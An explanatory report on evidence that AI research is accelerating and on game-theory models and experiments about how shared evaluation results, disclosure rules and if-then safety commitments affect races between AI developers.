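METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on staff, computing power and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

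Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggested that this was because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Overall, METR judged that the pace had doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

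The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October 2026, but the evidence for this guess is among the material that Anthropic removed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that one model was a jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The results from unreleased internal models make that argument much harder to defend. Developers who pool only the results of released models could therefore miss an acceleration that is already under way.

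In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, so a forecast triggered the commitment.

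### What acceleration does to extrapolation

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.

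Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace is proportional to the square root of their product. Doubling or tripling the pace with the same computing power would then require labour to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out faster, and Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the two matter equally.

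If better AI makes research faster and faster research makes better AI, doubling times will keep shrinking. Suppose one forecaster assumes that capability doubles every four months, and another that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before:

| Time from now | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 415 times |
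| 3 years | 512 times | 3.8 million times |

After a year, the difference between the two forecasts is well within the error of METR's measurements, so the data could hardly show which forecaster was right. After three years, the forecasts are very far apart. The second forecast can't hold for long, because it implies infinitely many doublings within 40 months. Shortages of computing power or good ideas would slow progress before then, but nobody knows when.

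### TasteVal

One possible limit is research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability with eight AI research tasks. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed AI agent wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At least two of 24 recruited experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

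A model that matches the expert's score with half the computing time has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

The quality of the final results, by contrast, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. Models' speed at reaching a good answer is improving much faster than their ability to find an excellent one. A forecast that is off by six months would be wrong by a factor of 4 on speed and 1.3 on quality, although both measures come from the same experiments.

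The tasks were also easier to check than most frontier research, and they did not test whether models can choose important problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, two models' multipliers roughly halved, though neither drop was statistically significant. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature. However, a larger budget might have improved Opus 5.5's results, since it cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

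Putting the new doubling time into an existing forecasting model moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes taste improves as fast in real laboratories as on their tasks.

### Whether a shared forecast narrows disagreement

The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, said that different experts thought slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress was possible. This was a fair account of their views, but it mostly recorded the disagreement, so a developer who expected slow progress could carry on as before.

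Forecasts that depend on a future test result seem more promising. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study with AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Researchers asked them to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The two groups' estimates of the chance of a threefold acceleration then moved closer together, to medians of 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. They would have learned little from AI beating people at day-long tasks, because many already expected that by 2027.

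People may change their minds less than they predict, but METR's report on Anthropic did change some forecasters' minds. Mowshowitz says that many shortened their timelines after reading it, while he changed his own only slightly because he already expected rapid progress. The others moved closer to his view only after seeing new evidence from inside a company.

Many forecasters start from METR's chart, so they can agree and all be wrong, as can evaluators who share the same tests. The International AI Safety Report could help more if its experts said in advance which test results would change their predicted dates, and by how much. A developer who expected slow progress would then find it harder to explain those results away.

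## When shared results speed up a race

A test result that shows danger is close can also show that a rival is ahead. When AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts, readers learned what an AI model could do to a well-protected target, and that OpenAI had such a model. A competitor could take this as a reason to slow down or to catch up. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that companies often cut short their planned safety evaluations when a rival announces a breakthrough.

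People could learn about the danger threshold from a trial of how much an unnamed model helps novices, and separately learn about a rival's position from a count of its chips. But most published evaluations name the model and give its score, so readers learn about both at once.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 succeeds 70% of the time and causes a disaster for everyone the other 30%. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between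 teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2. If neither team knows either team's capability, each has an even chance of winning. By cutting safety from 100% to 99%, a team raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so both teams stay fully safe.

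If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader sets its safety level no higher than its lead, because otherwise a rival that took no precautions would overtake it. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore sets its safety at 0.3, and the race ends in disaster 70% of the time. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

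| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Public information is usually the most dangerous, because teams cut corners when they find they are close. In the bottom row, however, it is safer than private information.

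The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins and that teams choose their level of safety once, with no chance to respond to each other. It also assumes that everyone knows exactly how much risk each level of safety involves. The only harmful information in the model is therefore about where teams stand relative to each other, and the model gives no reason to withhold information about where danger begins.

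*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck matters, so the state with the lower score sometimes wins. States compete more when they learn they are close and less when they learn they are far apart. Public information is riskier than private information only if the race is decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. In the paper's main example, public information becomes riskier when a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. Several AI developers have stayed close for years without any of them winning, which suggests that their race is less decisive than this, though a race to automate AI research might be different.

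Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond more to their rivals than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people race in pairs. Unsafe choices gave faster progress but raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose the unsafe option about equally often at 60% and 90%, but significantly more often when their opponent had just chosen it. The effect of falling behind, which the title emphasises, is less certain. It came from an exploratory analysis and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of that analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a shared danger.

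### Two firms and a moving threshold

AI developers can change course when they see what their rivals do, which the models above don't allow. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* when it develops at full speed, and shrink at a lower rate *β* when its rival does.

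In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is the same rate *λ* anywhere above the threshold. Racing together adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to the growth of both firms' profits, compared with keeping pace with the threshold. If *λ* is below this figure, the firms can't sustain pacing. When one firm is ahead of a rival that always races, racing adds (1 − *g*)*α* to the growth of the leader's profits. If *λ* is above that figure, the leader slows down even though its rival keeps racing, so constant racing is not an equilibrium. When *λ* is between the two figures, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

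In an invented example, *g* is one half, *α* is 50% a year and *β* is 45% a year. The firms then can't sustain pacing if the risk of disaster is below 2.5% a year, and constant racing is not an equilibrium if the risk is above 25% a year.

Suppose the risk of disaster is 10% a year and the firms discount future profits at 10% a year. If the firms are level and just past the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. But their existing models stay dangerous during the pause, and safety takes two years to catch up with each year of full-speed progress. Once the firms are about four years of progress past the threshold, a pause would have to last eight years, and they would have less than an even chance of avoiding disaster in that time. Beyond that point they keep racing to collect profits while they still can.

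So news about the danger threshold can speed up a race even if it reveals nothing about rivals. These firms had believed they were one year of progress past the threshold. If a shared evaluation showed that they were five years of progress past it, they would give up on pausing.

The pause also depends on both firms seeing the threshold and each other's capabilities. A firm that can hide new models until it deploys them can build a lead before its rival reacts. With the numbers above, the pause can hold only if models stay hidden for less than about 3.8 years. If the risk of disaster is 3% a year instead of 10%, the limit falls to three and a half months, because the firms have less to fear from a race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this period.

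Secrecy comes out better in Armstrong and colleagues' model and openness in this one, mainly because the firms here can respond to what they see. A firm that knows its rival will notice and retaliate has less to gain from speeding up. AI developers seem closer to this situation, since they make many decisions over several years. But unlike AI developers, the firms in the model know exactly where the threshold is.

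### The same warning at different gaps

How rivals react to evidence of danger also depends on how far apart they are in the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that pauses keeps developing, more slowly but with full safety, and can still win. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is *C* times as bad as a safe win is good.

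When the winner takes everything and the more capable state usually wins, the paper's formulas give the leader a 73% chance of winning at a capability gap of 0.1, 88% at 0.2 and 98% at 0.4, if both states make the same choice.

| Gap | *C* = 2 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coordination problem | Coordination problem | Coordination problem |
| 0.1 | Both race | Coordination problem | Both pause |
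| 0.2 | Only the laggard races | Both pause | Both pause |
| 0.4 | Only the laggard races | Only the laggard races | Both pause |

In a coordination problem, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. Suppose new evidence raises both states' estimate of *C* from 2 to 4. At a gap of 0.1, this turns a certain race into a coordination problem that diplomacy might solve. At 0.2, the laggard stops racing and both pause. At 0.4, nothing changes, because the laggard values a safe defeat at nothing and has almost no chance of winning unless it races.

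One published result could also change both states' beliefs about the gap. If they had thought the gap was 0.2 and the result showed it was 0.4, the laggard would keep racing, even though the news about danger alone would have led both states to pause.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. In Tan's model, a catastrophe harms both players equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a player decides whether to deploy first. Evidence of danger then has no effect, and even a smaller disaster would not slow the race. Tan gets this result by assuming that the rival will press ahead regardless and that coming second is worth almost nothing. If one player's restraint makes the other more likely to hold back, that restraint reduces the total risk and the harm no longer cancels out.

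### Reasons to understate or overstate

In all these models, whatever players learn about each other is true. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave the choice of what to disclose to future work, but their historical cases show why a state might mislead its rivals. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, and its rivals did not start a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. Khrushchev's bluff may have been meant to discourage a race, but it sped one up. The United States rushed to build its own missiles, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

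To avoid provoking rivals or having to add expensive safeguards, an AI developer might understate a model's abilities. It might overstate them to attract customers and investors, or to convince a trailing rival that it can't catch up. It could also exaggerate the danger so that governments restrain its competitors. Critics of the AI companies' call for a slowdown already suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the leading firms.

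Understated results are probably harder to catch than exaggerated ones. Outsiders can expose an exaggeration by testing the model once it is public, but a developer that made little effort to draw out its model's abilities can say that it tried and found nothing.

This hurts honest developers too. Suppose 30% of new models are dangerous, and half of the developers with a dangerous model report that it is safe. A model reported as safe then has an 18% chance of being dangerous, and rivals can't tell which reports to believe.

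### Sharing the danger and hiding the lead

One remedy is for evaluators to publish a judgement without the score. They could announce that a model had crossed a capability threshold but not by how much, or that some developer had crossed it but not which one. Rivals would still learn something about the gap between them, but less than they would from scores. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with *μ* at 2, the average gap between two teams is 0.67. If an evaluator announced only that both teams were above 1, the expected gap would halve to 0.33, and knowing that they were close would tempt them to cut corners. Announcing that at least one developer had crossed the threshold would reveal less, but there are so few leading developers that people would probably guess which one.

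Hiding scores also makes it harder for developers to check that their rivals are holding back, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis need to be able to check. A trusted intermediary could solve much of this problem by examining every developer's internal models and reporting only whether each developer was keeping to an agreed pace. Developers would know if a rival broke the agreement without learning how its models worked or exactly how good they were. If the intermediary ran its own tests, developers would also find it harder to understate their models' capabilities. But it would have to report quickly, since any delay gives a developer more time to build a hidden lead. It also could not vouch for developers that refused it access.

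A laggard may want to race even if it trusts the intermediary. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the rivals, so negotiators would need to know roughly how large the gap is, which an intermediary could tell them privately.

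Simultaneous disclosure addresses the disadvantage of going first. If developers publish one at a time, the first to admit that its model is dangerous gives its rivals a target, and they can adjust their own reports in response. An intermediary could collect sealed results and release them all on the same day, as in a sealed-bid auction. Everyone would still see the gaps between developers afterwards, so this would work best for judgements published without scores.

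How quickly firms learn that a rival has stopped also matters. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that can each stop development for good, but learn only after a delay whether the other has stopped. Each also suspects that the other may be one that never stops. If the delay is long, reasonable firms can agree to stop on the same date, because waiting to check would be too dangerous. If it is shorter, each prefers to continue until it sees that the other has stopped, so the agreement fails. If it is very short, one firm can stop first and expect a reasonable rival to follow almost immediately.

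In one example, a firm gives its rival only an 8% chance of being reasonable. If the model's unit of time is a year, the firms can stop together when the average delay is above 2.3 years, and one will stop first when it is below about seven months. In between, they race until a disaster happens. A disclosure rule that cut the delay from three years to one would therefore do harm, while cutting it to a month would prevent a race between reasonable firms.

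## Why players act late

Groups can miss a threshold even when most members intend to pay, because each waits too long. Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* that groups facing a 90% risk in Milinski and colleagues' 2008 experiment shifted their payments significantly towards the second half of the game. Many of these groups then fell just short. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, call a narrow miss the worst possible result, since the players have paid nearly enough and will probably lose the rest of their money anyway.

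The rules did little to penalise late payment. Six players paying the maximum of €4 a round could raise exactly the €120 target in five rounds, so a group that had paid nothing by half-time could still reach it if everyone paid the maximum in each remaining round. A euro paid in round 10 also counted as much as a euro paid in round 1. Safeguards for AI, however, take time to build, so money spent on them at the last moment may achieve nothing.

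### A game with two rounds

Hilbe and colleagues explain the delay with a two-player game. Suppose each player has €40 and can pay €20 or nothing in each of two rounds. Together they must pay at least €40 over the two rounds. If they pay less, each player loses their remaining money with probability *p*.

If there were only one round, a player would have to guess the chance, *y*, that the partner pays €20. A player who pays €20 keeps the other €20 if the partner pays too, and an average of (1 − *p*) × €20 if not. A player who pays nothing keeps an average of (1 − *p*) × €40 either way. Paying is better when *y* is above (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 67% at a 60% risk and 11% at a 90% risk. Below a 50% risk, paying is never better.

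With two rounds, a player can respond to what the partner did in the first. A conditional cooperator pays nothing at first, and pays in round 2 only if the partner has already paid. A wait-and-see player also pays nothing at first, but pays in round 2 only if the partner has not. At a 90% risk, a player's average take-home depends on the partner as follows:

| Partner | Player never pays | Player pays in round 1 | Player pays in round 2 |
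|---|---|---|---|
| Never pays | €4 | €2 | €2 |
| Always pays in round 1 | €4 | €20 | €20 |
| Always pays in round 2 | €4 | €20 | €20 |
| Conditional cooperator | €4 | €20 | €2 |
| Wait-and-see | €4 | €2 | €20 |

Contributing early persuades conditional cooperators to contribute too, but wait-and-see players take it as a reason to contribute nothing. Whether a player should contribute early or late depends on which kind of partner is more common.

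Hilbe and colleagues simulated 20,000 populations with random mixes of strategies. Strategies that earned more became more common. When the risk of loss after failure was below 50%, players stopped paying altogether. At intermediate risks, most players paid early, because there were enough conditional cooperators to reward them. At higher risks, players moved their payments to the second round, and when failure meant certain loss, late payments were twice as common as early ones.

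Conditional cooperators probably become rarer at high risk because they do badly against each other: each waits for the other to pay, and neither does. When failure carries a 60% risk of losing their money, they still keep an average of €16 each, but when the loss is certain they keep nothing.

The second round also made cooperation more likely. More of the simulated populations learned to reach the target than in the one-round game, and average earnings rose most at intermediate risks. The economist Thomas Schelling had explained in 1960 why paying in stages helps. If two parties each promise a million dollars, whoever pays first could lose the full million if the other cheats. If they pay in small instalments, each can test the other's good faith while risking only a small sum.

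Early rounds help players cooperate, even though most contributions come in the late ones. In the simulations, early contributions got cooperation started by drawing in conditional cooperators. Once most players were cooperating, they learned to delay, because a player who contributes late is harder to exploit.

At one level of risk, pairs almost always reached the target, while groups of 12 typically failed. More rounds helped larger groups and narrowed the gap, but some still failed with 12 rounds and a risk close to 100%.

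Hilbe and colleagues simulated players under the rules of the 2008 experiment, and these players delayed more than the students had. One possible reason is that the students played only once and had no chance to learn that waiting was to their advantage. This would be a concern for AI, because developers face a similar decision with every new model and so could learn to wait.

The benefit of extra rounds also depends on players seeing each other's payments. Developers can see that a rival has published a safety policy, but often can't see how much the rival spends on following it. Extra rounds may therefore do less to help developers coordinate than they did for the students, while leaving them just as much reason to wait.

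### Three reasons to wait

Free riding is the most obvious motive. A player who waits may find that the others have paid more than their share. In the 2008 game, waiting also limited what the others could ask for. Someone who had paid nothing by half-time could pay at most €20 in the remaining rounds, which was a fair share. The others therefore knew that this player could not cover anyone else's shortfall. Similarly, a developer that puts off work on security can later truthfully say it has no time to do more than the minimum.

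Players may also delay because they fear that the group will fail and waste their money, but for a purely selfish player this fear should be weakest when the risk is highest. If a group misses the target at a 90% risk, each euro a player contributed would have been worth only 10 cents on average had the player kept it. At a 10% risk, it would have been worth 90 cents. Fear of losing money therefore explains little of the delay in the 90% groups, though people may hate being the only one who paid, even when they lose little by it.

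The remaining reason to act late is the hope of learning something. *Can Communication Mitigate Strategic Delays in Investment Timing?* (Mermer, Onderstal and Sonnemans, 2023) studied this motive with 160 people in Amsterdam. Players chose when to invest in a project that had a 50% chance of being worthless. Only the earliest investor paid, but everyone learned the result and shared the benefits. The project lost 1% of its starting value for each step of delay on a scale from 0 to 100.

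A player who invested immediately and alone earned 25 points on average, while a partner who waited earned 50. If both invested immediately, they split the cost and earned 37.5 each. Some players could also chat with the others before deciding.

| Average delay | Pairs | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | 42 | 22 |
| Optional chat | 25 | 17 |

Pairs who couldn't talk lost about 42% of the project's value by waiting. Chatting helped pairs significantly, and those that agreed on a time had an average delay of only 5. Chatting helped groups of four significantly only in their first game.

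Nearly a third of players in pairs refused to chat, even though it was free. When only one player refused, that player earned 20 points on average and the other earned 13, because the player willing to chat usually invested first. Refusing to chat signaled that someone else would have to invest. In groups of four, the players in the chat sometimes noticed that others had stayed out, and chose a long delay rather than invest for the others' benefit.

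Groups of four were faster than pairs, though their members were not noticeably more willing to invest. One volunteer was enough, and a larger group was more likely to contain one. This is encouraging for tasks that a single AI developer can do for everyone, such as testing whether an expensive kind of monitoring works, but less so when every developer has to hold back.

Mermer and colleagues' game can't separate learning from free riding, because players who waited for the news also avoided paying. The distinction matters in practice because a credible promise from rivals should reassure a developer that fears wasting its money, but gives a developer that is waiting for a test result no reason to move sooner.

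People may also delay for reasons that have little to do with strategy. *Do Teams Procrastinate?* (2016) describes an experiment in which two people worked on a joint project and got paid only if it succeeded. When both could choose their effort, some left it late, as theories of rational procrastination predict. In two other versions, the researchers fixed one member's effort in advance, either in every period or only just before the deadline. The other member's behaviour in these versions suggested that people delayed out of concern for their partner rather than to exploit them, so late effort alone is poor evidence of free riding.

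### When nobody knows the deadline

All these players knew how long they had. In a 2020 experiment, Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested what happens when players don't know. They ran the 90% game with 246 people in 41 groups. Some groups knew that it would last ten rounds. For others, each round from the eighth onwards had a one-in-three chance of being the last, determined by a die roll. In a third version, the rolls began after the sixth round, and the chance was one in five.

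The players knew that the game lasted ten rounds on average. But it had a 56% chance of ending before round 10 in the second version and a 59% chance in the third, so a group that paced itself for ten rounds would probably run out of time.

Players responded to an uncertain end by paying earlier. Groups that knew when the game would end paid close to the minimum needed in each round, and the successful ones reached the target only in the last round. When the end was uncertain, successful groups reached the target by round 8 on average. That was early enough in the second version, which always lasted at least eight rounds. In the third, there was a 36% chance that the game would already be over.

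Groups did not succeed more often when players paid earlier. The success rate did not change significantly in the second version and seemed to be lower in the third. Payments also became more unequal, as more players gave either more or less than a fair share. In the successful groups, players paid more after the others had paid more, a pattern that did not appear when the end was known.

The inequality may matter more for AI than it did in the laboratory, because one developer's extra caution may not make up for another's carelessness.

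Players have a further reason to act early when a disaster can strike more than once. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues, 2018) modelled games in which a loss could occur in every round, only in the first, only in the last, or in one random round. Acting quickly did better than waiting unless players knew when the loss would come and could remove the risk by paying.

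Suppose a player has €100, and a disaster that destroys half of the player's money has a 50% chance of striking in each of two rounds. Paying €20 cuts the chance to 10% in each remaining round. A player who pays before the first round ends up with €72.20 on average, compared with €52.25 for one who pays before the second. If disaster can strike only in the second round, both players average €76, so waiting costs nothing.

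Abou Chakra and colleagues also found that players acted early even when losses were only partial, as long as the losses could recur. Similarly, a series of moderate losses from AI incidents that fell on careless developers might make them act sooner than the prospect of one enormous loss at an unknown date.

### How common late payment is

Later experiments suggest that the delay in the 2008 experiment is not typical:

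| Experiment | What players knew | When they paid |
|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues, 2008, at 90% risk | Threshold and end date | More in the second half |
| Milinski and colleagues, 2011, with a final target only | Threshold and end date | About evenly |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2020 | Threshold and end date | About evenly |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2020 | Threshold but not end date | Earlier |
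| Hurlstone and colleagues, 2025 | Threshold and end date | About evenly |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, 2025, without a warning | End date but not threshold | Less and less |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, 2026, without a warning | End date, and in some groups the threshold | About evenly |

The 2025 and 2026 groups exchanged proposals and pledges, which might have discouraged delay. But the 2020 groups paid fairly evenly when they knew the end date, although they could not communicate. Still, paying evenly is not especially safe, because the 2020 groups that failed with a known end date always came very close to the target and had no rounds left to make up the difference.

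The declining payments in the 2025 experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues are a different problem from lateness. When groups faced a wide range of possible thresholds and had no warning to narrow it, payments fell significantly over the ten rounds (p = 0.004), and fell faster after the second set of pledges. These players seem to have gradually given up rather than saved their money for a final effort.

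This decline isn't universal either. In Hurlstone and colleagues' 2026 experiment, groups whose range stayed wide paid about as much in the second half as in the first. The ranges were narrower than in 2025, which may have made steady effort seem more worthwhile.

### When players know that information is coming

The players in the 2025 and 2026 experiments did not know that a warning would come, so they had no reason to hold money back until they learned more. An if-then commitment creates the opposite situation, because a developer announces in advance that it will test its models and act on the results.

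The warning would have been much less useful if the players in those experiments had expected it and waited for it. In the 2025 experiment, a group that paid nothing for five rounds could have raised at most $120 afterwards, which would have given it only an even chance of success after the precise warning. In the 2026 experiment, such a group would have been certain to fail after either warning, because it could no longer have raised enough to reach even the bottom of the new range.

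Waiting can still be sensible. Suppose a safeguard costs *c*, and there is a probability *q* that a company will turn out to need it. If the company waits for a test, it saves the cost of an unnecessary safeguard, which is worth (1 − *q*)*c* on average. But if it does need the safeguard, there is a probability *d* that the result comes too late and the company suffers a loss *X*. It does better by waiting when

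(1 − *q*)*c* > *q* × *d* × *X*

For example, suppose a safeguard costs $100 million, there is a 20% chance it will be needed, and the company loses $2 billion if it is needed but comes too late. Waiting saves $80 million on average, and is worth the risk for the company if the chance that a needed safeguard comes too late is below 20%. If the total loss to everyone is $20 billion, waiting is worth the risk for society only if that chance is below 2%. When the chance is between 2% and 20%, the company waits even though everyone else would want it to act.

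*Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (Diekert et al., 2025) models a warning system that raises an alarm when an indicator passes a set value. People who rely on such a system can treat the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety, but this is reasonable only if the system rarely misses danger.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its next model is dangerous, and has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 8%. But if the test catches only 30% of dangerous models because of poor elicitation, the chance is still about 23%. A developer that waits for a positive result before acting could therefore be too confident that its model is safe.

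The prospect of information can harm a group even when the information is accurate. Kolstad and Ulph (2008) modelled countries forming a climate treaty while uncertain how much damage warming will do. They found that the possibility of learning more about the damage generally reduced what the treaty could achieve. A single decision-maker can ignore information and so can't be worse off for having it, but a group can be, because its members also respond to what the others will do with it.

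Suppose 20 countries can each cut emissions at a cost of $10 billion. Each cut is equally likely to be worth $1 billion or $5 billion to every country. If a treaty has more members than it needs to make the cuts worthwhile for them, some will leave and benefit from the others' cuts without making their own. The treaty therefore ends up with just enough members, assuming countries will take part if they break even.

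| What countries know when they join | Members | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Each cut is worth $1 billion | 10 | $100 billion |
| Each cut is worth $5 billion | 2 | $180 billion |
| Only the odds (an average of $3 billion) | 4 | $200 billion |

The countries gain $140 billion on average if they learn the truth before joining, compared with $200 billion if they never learn it. When cuts are most valuable, two countries are enough to sustain a treaty, and the other 18 stay out. Finus and Pintassilgo (2013), in *The role of uncertainty and learning for the success of international climate agreements*, call it a paradox that a "veil of uncertainty" can help countries cooperate, even though governments often use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing.

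These treaty models deal with uncertainty about damage, which did little to reduce cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, and the example has no threshold. The models show that expecting to learn more can make cooperation harder, but not that it would do so for AI.

The effect also depends on when countries commit. In Ulph's *International environmental agreements with a stock pollutant, uncertainty and learning* (2004), expecting to learn more does not leave countries worse off if they join a treaty permanently at the start, unless the expected damage and the uncertainty are both high. If they can decide in each period whether to belong, expecting to learn more leads more of them to join later but leaves the world worse off overall. AI companies' safety policies are closer to the second arrangement, because a company can rewrite its policy after seeing the test result.

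## If-then commitments and the delay between trigger and response

Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises costly safeguards but deliberately waits to put them in place until a test shows that a model has a stated capability. Whether waiting is prudent or dangerous depends largely on how long the safeguards take to build after the test.

### Karnofsky's case

In the 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about AI can still agree on such a promise. People who expect dangerous models soon will expect the promise to produce strong safeguards soon, while those who think such models are decades away will expect it to require little more than testing. Test designers can also use the promise to work out what they need to find out, and a company that forecasts when its models will have the capability can plan backwards from that date.

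Karnofsky's main example, a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, has a fairly specific trigger. The novice would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and the model would have to give them a substantial chance of success, possibly above 10%. If the safeguards against misuse and theft aren't ready, the developer doesn't deploy or even store the model. Someone also has to decide how often to test, and someone has to judge whether the model has the capability and whether the safeguards are good enough. Karnofsky expected companies to do the judging at first, but thought the system would eventually need outside auditors and regulation.

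*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests six capabilities that could serve as triggers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: coaching a non-expert, and helping a moderately funded state programme make far more damaging weapons. Two concern hacking: greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a similarly funded state programme, and finding or exploiting valuable new software flaws much faster. The other two are making professional persuasion far more cost-effective, and automating or greatly speeding up AI research.

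To make the list, a capability had to carry a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or at least a real chance of causing more than $100 billion. It also had to require safeguards that are hard to build, because developers can add quick, easy ones as soon as a risk looks plausible. Fraud may not qualify, since banks could improve their defences after the first incidents. These criteria are sensible, but they select the dangers whose safeguards take longest to build, and a late trigger does the most harm in those cases.

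Karnofsky pairs the capabilities with "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could practically run. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but no better test would be available, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should act as if the danger may well be real.

### How far capability can grow before safeguards work

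Suppose a developer tests its models every *E* months, its safeguards take *L* months to build after a trigger, and capability doubles every *D* months. In the worst case, a model reaches the capability threshold just after a test. The developer finds out *E* months later, and the safeguards start working *L* months after that. If development continues throughout, capability grows by a factor of

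2^((*E* + *L*)/*D*)

Suppose *E* is 3 months, *L* is 9 months and *D* is 4 months. The total delay is 12 months, or three doublings, so the factor is 8. The developer must therefore set the trigger at one-eighth of the dangerous level to have working safeguards by the time its models are dangerous. If a model crosses the trigger halfway between two tests, the factor is about 6.

The table keeps the test interval at three months:

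| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 9 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |
| 18 months | 8 | 38 | about 1,400 |

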